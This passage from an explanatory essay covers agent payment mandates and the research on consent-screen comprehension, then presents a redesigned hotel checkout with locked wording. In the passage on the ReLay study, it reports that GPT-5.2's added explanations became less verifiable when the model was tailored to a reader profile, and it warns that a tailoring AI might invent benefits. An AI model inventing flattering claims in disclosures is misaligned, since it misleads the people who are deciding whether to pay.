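A user who won't be present for the purchase can sign limits on it in advance. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the seller's software checks that the purchase fits the limits. A guest could set a $400 maximum, for example. "No renewals" would work only if someone has defined that limit in a form the software can check.

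These approvals are durable evidence because, under UCP, Google's wider commerce protocol, other parties can verify them months later. The signature from the agent's side also covers the seller's signature, so neither side can change its part of the deal without detection. But the signature doesn't cover how the display looked, so AP2 overstates what the verified records prove when it describes them as evidence of what the user "saw". AP2 also leaves the contents of the checkout to the seller and the commerce protocol. If the hotel omits the $14.99, the guest can produce a valid signature on an offer that doesn't mention it.

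The hotel can close that gap by including the renewal terms and the exact locked wording in the checkout data. Even then, the signature proves only what the guest approved, not that they understood it.

The formats are likely to change. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets login standards, announced in April that it would develop common specifications from AP2 and a Mastercard system called Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, which maintains chip-card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments made by agents. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the parties to a card payment see information about what the consumer authorised the agent to do.

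### Whether adapted explanations help people understand

The main argument for having AI compose the screen is that one wording can't suit everyone. Guests who read little English, use a screen reader or have just had a flight cancelled may each need the same offer explained differently.

Some experiments support this. For *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026) held simulated consultations with 91 Bengali- and Sylheti-speaking adults in London who preferred not to get medical information in English. Everyone had an interpreter. Of those who also received a professionally translated bilingual form, 60 percent understood that the treatment would not cure the cancer, compared with 35 percent of those with an English form.

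In an earlier part of the same study, Google Translate's version of an information booklet contained 11 errors that changed the meaning, while the professional version contained one. One of Google's errors turned a sentence about medicine killing cancer cells into an instruction to the patient to kill them. But readers of both versions did equally badly, and only about 16 percent understood the aim of the treatment. Better translation evidently doesn't help much if people can't understand the document anyway.

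Plain wording can also help, but shorter isn't always clearer. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave 334 American adults one of three forms for the same medical study. Readers of the original 21-page form answered 65.7 percent of questions correctly. Readers of a 14-page version in simpler language answered 79.3 percent correctly, but readers of a three-page version managed only 69.3 percent, which was not significantly better than the original. A hotel that tells its model to "keep it short" could lose the benefit of plain language in the same way.

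Personalisation by AI has a similar mix of benefits and risks. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people read expert summaries of health research, then put questions to a chatbot about other research and read AI summaries based on their questions. Their average comprehension score rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the AI ones. Everyone read the expert summaries first, and only the AI version came with a chatbot, so personalisation may not explain the whole gain. In a separate test of the models, the researchers could verify 64 percent of the explanations that GPT-5.2 added, but this fell to 51 percent when the model was given a structured profile of the reader. An AI that tailors its text to a hotel guest might invent a benefit that the guest would like.

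Other experiments found little or no effect. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested recommended ways to simplify privacy notices, including warning boxes about the terms people would least expect. None of these methods left people better informed or changed their behavior.

*Testing the Effectiveness of Consumer Financial Disclosure* reports trials in which 124,000 British savers received information about better accounts, including one at their own bank that was better in every way. Switching took about 15 minutes and would have earned them an average of $190 a year, but few switched. Some letters used the customer's own balance to show the possible gain, according to J-PAL's *The Effectiveness of Financial Disclosure in the United Kingdom*. The trials measured switching rather than understanding, so some savers may have understood the letter and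 not bothered to switch.

*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a consent screen. The researchers showed 293 parents the privacy policy of a children's learning app in one of six designs, then asked six questions about it. At least five questions were answered correctly by 17.4 percent of parents who saw plain text and 41.7 percent of those who also saw a slide recap afterward, the best result. However, no design reliably beat plain text after correction for multiple comparisons. Each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement.

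Understanding also made almost no difference to whether the parents agreed. In the three designs that let everyone consent, 97.3 percent of those who failed the quiz consented, compared with 96.9 percent of those who passed. The more demanding designs also took more time and effort. Parents spent a median of 10 seconds on the plain text and 55 seconds on a version split into timed sections. In the design that added explanations and a second quiz for those who failed the first, 44 percent called the process a burden, compared with 17 percent for plain text.

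Motivation may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Wulf found that people read, remembered and understood more of improved contract terms when they had a real incentive to learn their rights. A guest about to spend $360 has some incentive, but is probably more interested in getting a room than in the membership's renewal date.

People are also poor judges of their own understanding. About 95 percent of Emanuel and colleagues' participants felt well informed, whichever form they had read, and Chan and colleagues found no correlation between how highly people rated a summary and how well they understood it. That is another reason for a hotel not to rely on satisfaction ratings.

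The evidence is better for good translation and plain, complete wording than for personalisation by AI. The hotel should therefore have professionals write and translate the locked text, and add the AI's explanation only if tests show that it helps. Plain language can't replace missing facts. In *Senseful Consense*, Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026) rewrote the text of 200 cookie banners and lowered the reading level from college graduate to seventh grade, but the rewritten banners still lacked whatever the originals had left out.

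### The hotel's screen, rewritten

The new version has three short screens. The AI writes only the sentences in italics, and the rest is locked wording or comes from the hotel's data. The guest is booking on 5 April 2027, and the first screen appears before the hotel asks for a card.

> The Alder Hotel, one night, Friday 9 April 2027
>
> *You asked for a quiet room. This one faces the garden, away from the road.*
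>
> Choose a price:
>
> ○ Room only: $400 today. No membership.
>
> ○ Room with membership: $360 today. The membership is free until 4 May 2027, then costs $14.99 a month from 5 May until you cancel. If you keep it for the first year, you will pay $164.89 in membership fees. You can cancel online at any time under Account > Membership.
>
> *If this is your only stay with us, the membership saves you money only if you cancel early.*
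>
> Buttons: "Continue" and "Leave without booking"

A guest who chooses the membership then sees this:

> Check and pay
>
> Room: $360, paid today to The Alder Hotel
>
> Membership: free through 4 May 2027, then $14.99 a month until you cancel
>
> Card to charge for both: (space for card details)
>
> ☐ I agree to join the membership and pay $14.99 a month from 5 May 2027 until I cancel.
>
> ☐ I agree to the Booking Terms. Under these terms, disputes go to a private arbitrator instead of a court.
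>
> By pressing "Pay $360 and join", you book the room, start the membership and accept the Booking Terms.
>
> Buttons: "Pay $360 and join" and "Go back"

The last screen appears after the hotel has confirmed the booking:

> Your room is booked.
>
> May The Alder Hotel give Northline Airways the dates and places of your past stays, so that Northline can email you flight offers? You can stop this at any time under Account > Privacy. Your answer doesn't affect your booking or its price.
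>
> [Share] [Don't share]

The guest now sees the $400 and $360 prices together, with neither selected in advance. The renewal terms come before the card details, as ROSCA requires, and they are in the same black type as the price. None of the laws discussed here specifically requires the $164.89 figure, but the screen includes it because the original encouraged guests to think $360 was the whole cost.

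On the payment screen, a guest checks the first empty box to agree separately to the renewal terms, as California requires. The second box makes the booking terms a clickwrap and mentions arbitration, so a guest doesn't have to open a link to learn about it. The words "Booking Terms" are a blue, underlined link. The sentence above the buttons repeats the button's label word for word, which avoids the mismatch that hurt ClassPass. Unlike "Yes," the label mentions paying and joining.

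The hotel needs a few locked variants. If the guest chooses the room alone, the membership line and its box disappear and the button reads "Pay $400". For a guest in the EU, the button reads "Order with obligation to pay" and the sentence above it changes to match. The EU version also omits the arbitration clause, which would probably be unenforceable under consumer law there.

The data request follows the version that would probably pass under the GDPR, but adds the hotel's name and a statement to the guest that the answer doesn't affect the booking or its price.

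The AI now contributes only three sentences to the screen, though it can still answer questions in the chat and reword the offer for someone who is confused. The hotel also gives up some income, since the vague screen in the earlier invented test got more acceptances, though mostly from guests who didn't know about the monthly charge.

### Signs that a screen is failing

A screen can pass every check and still mislead people. The hotel should switch to the fixed screen and investigate if it notices any of these signs:

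- Acceptance rises while fewer guests can correctly state the monthly price.
- Early cancellations cluster on one wording of the AI's explanation.
- Many guests press the payment button faster than anyone could read the terms.
- Guests who use one language or one type of phone accept far more often than everybody else.
- The checks suddenly reject many more screens than usual, or reject none, which may mean they have stopped running.
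- Support staff keep getting the same question, such as "What is this $14.99?"
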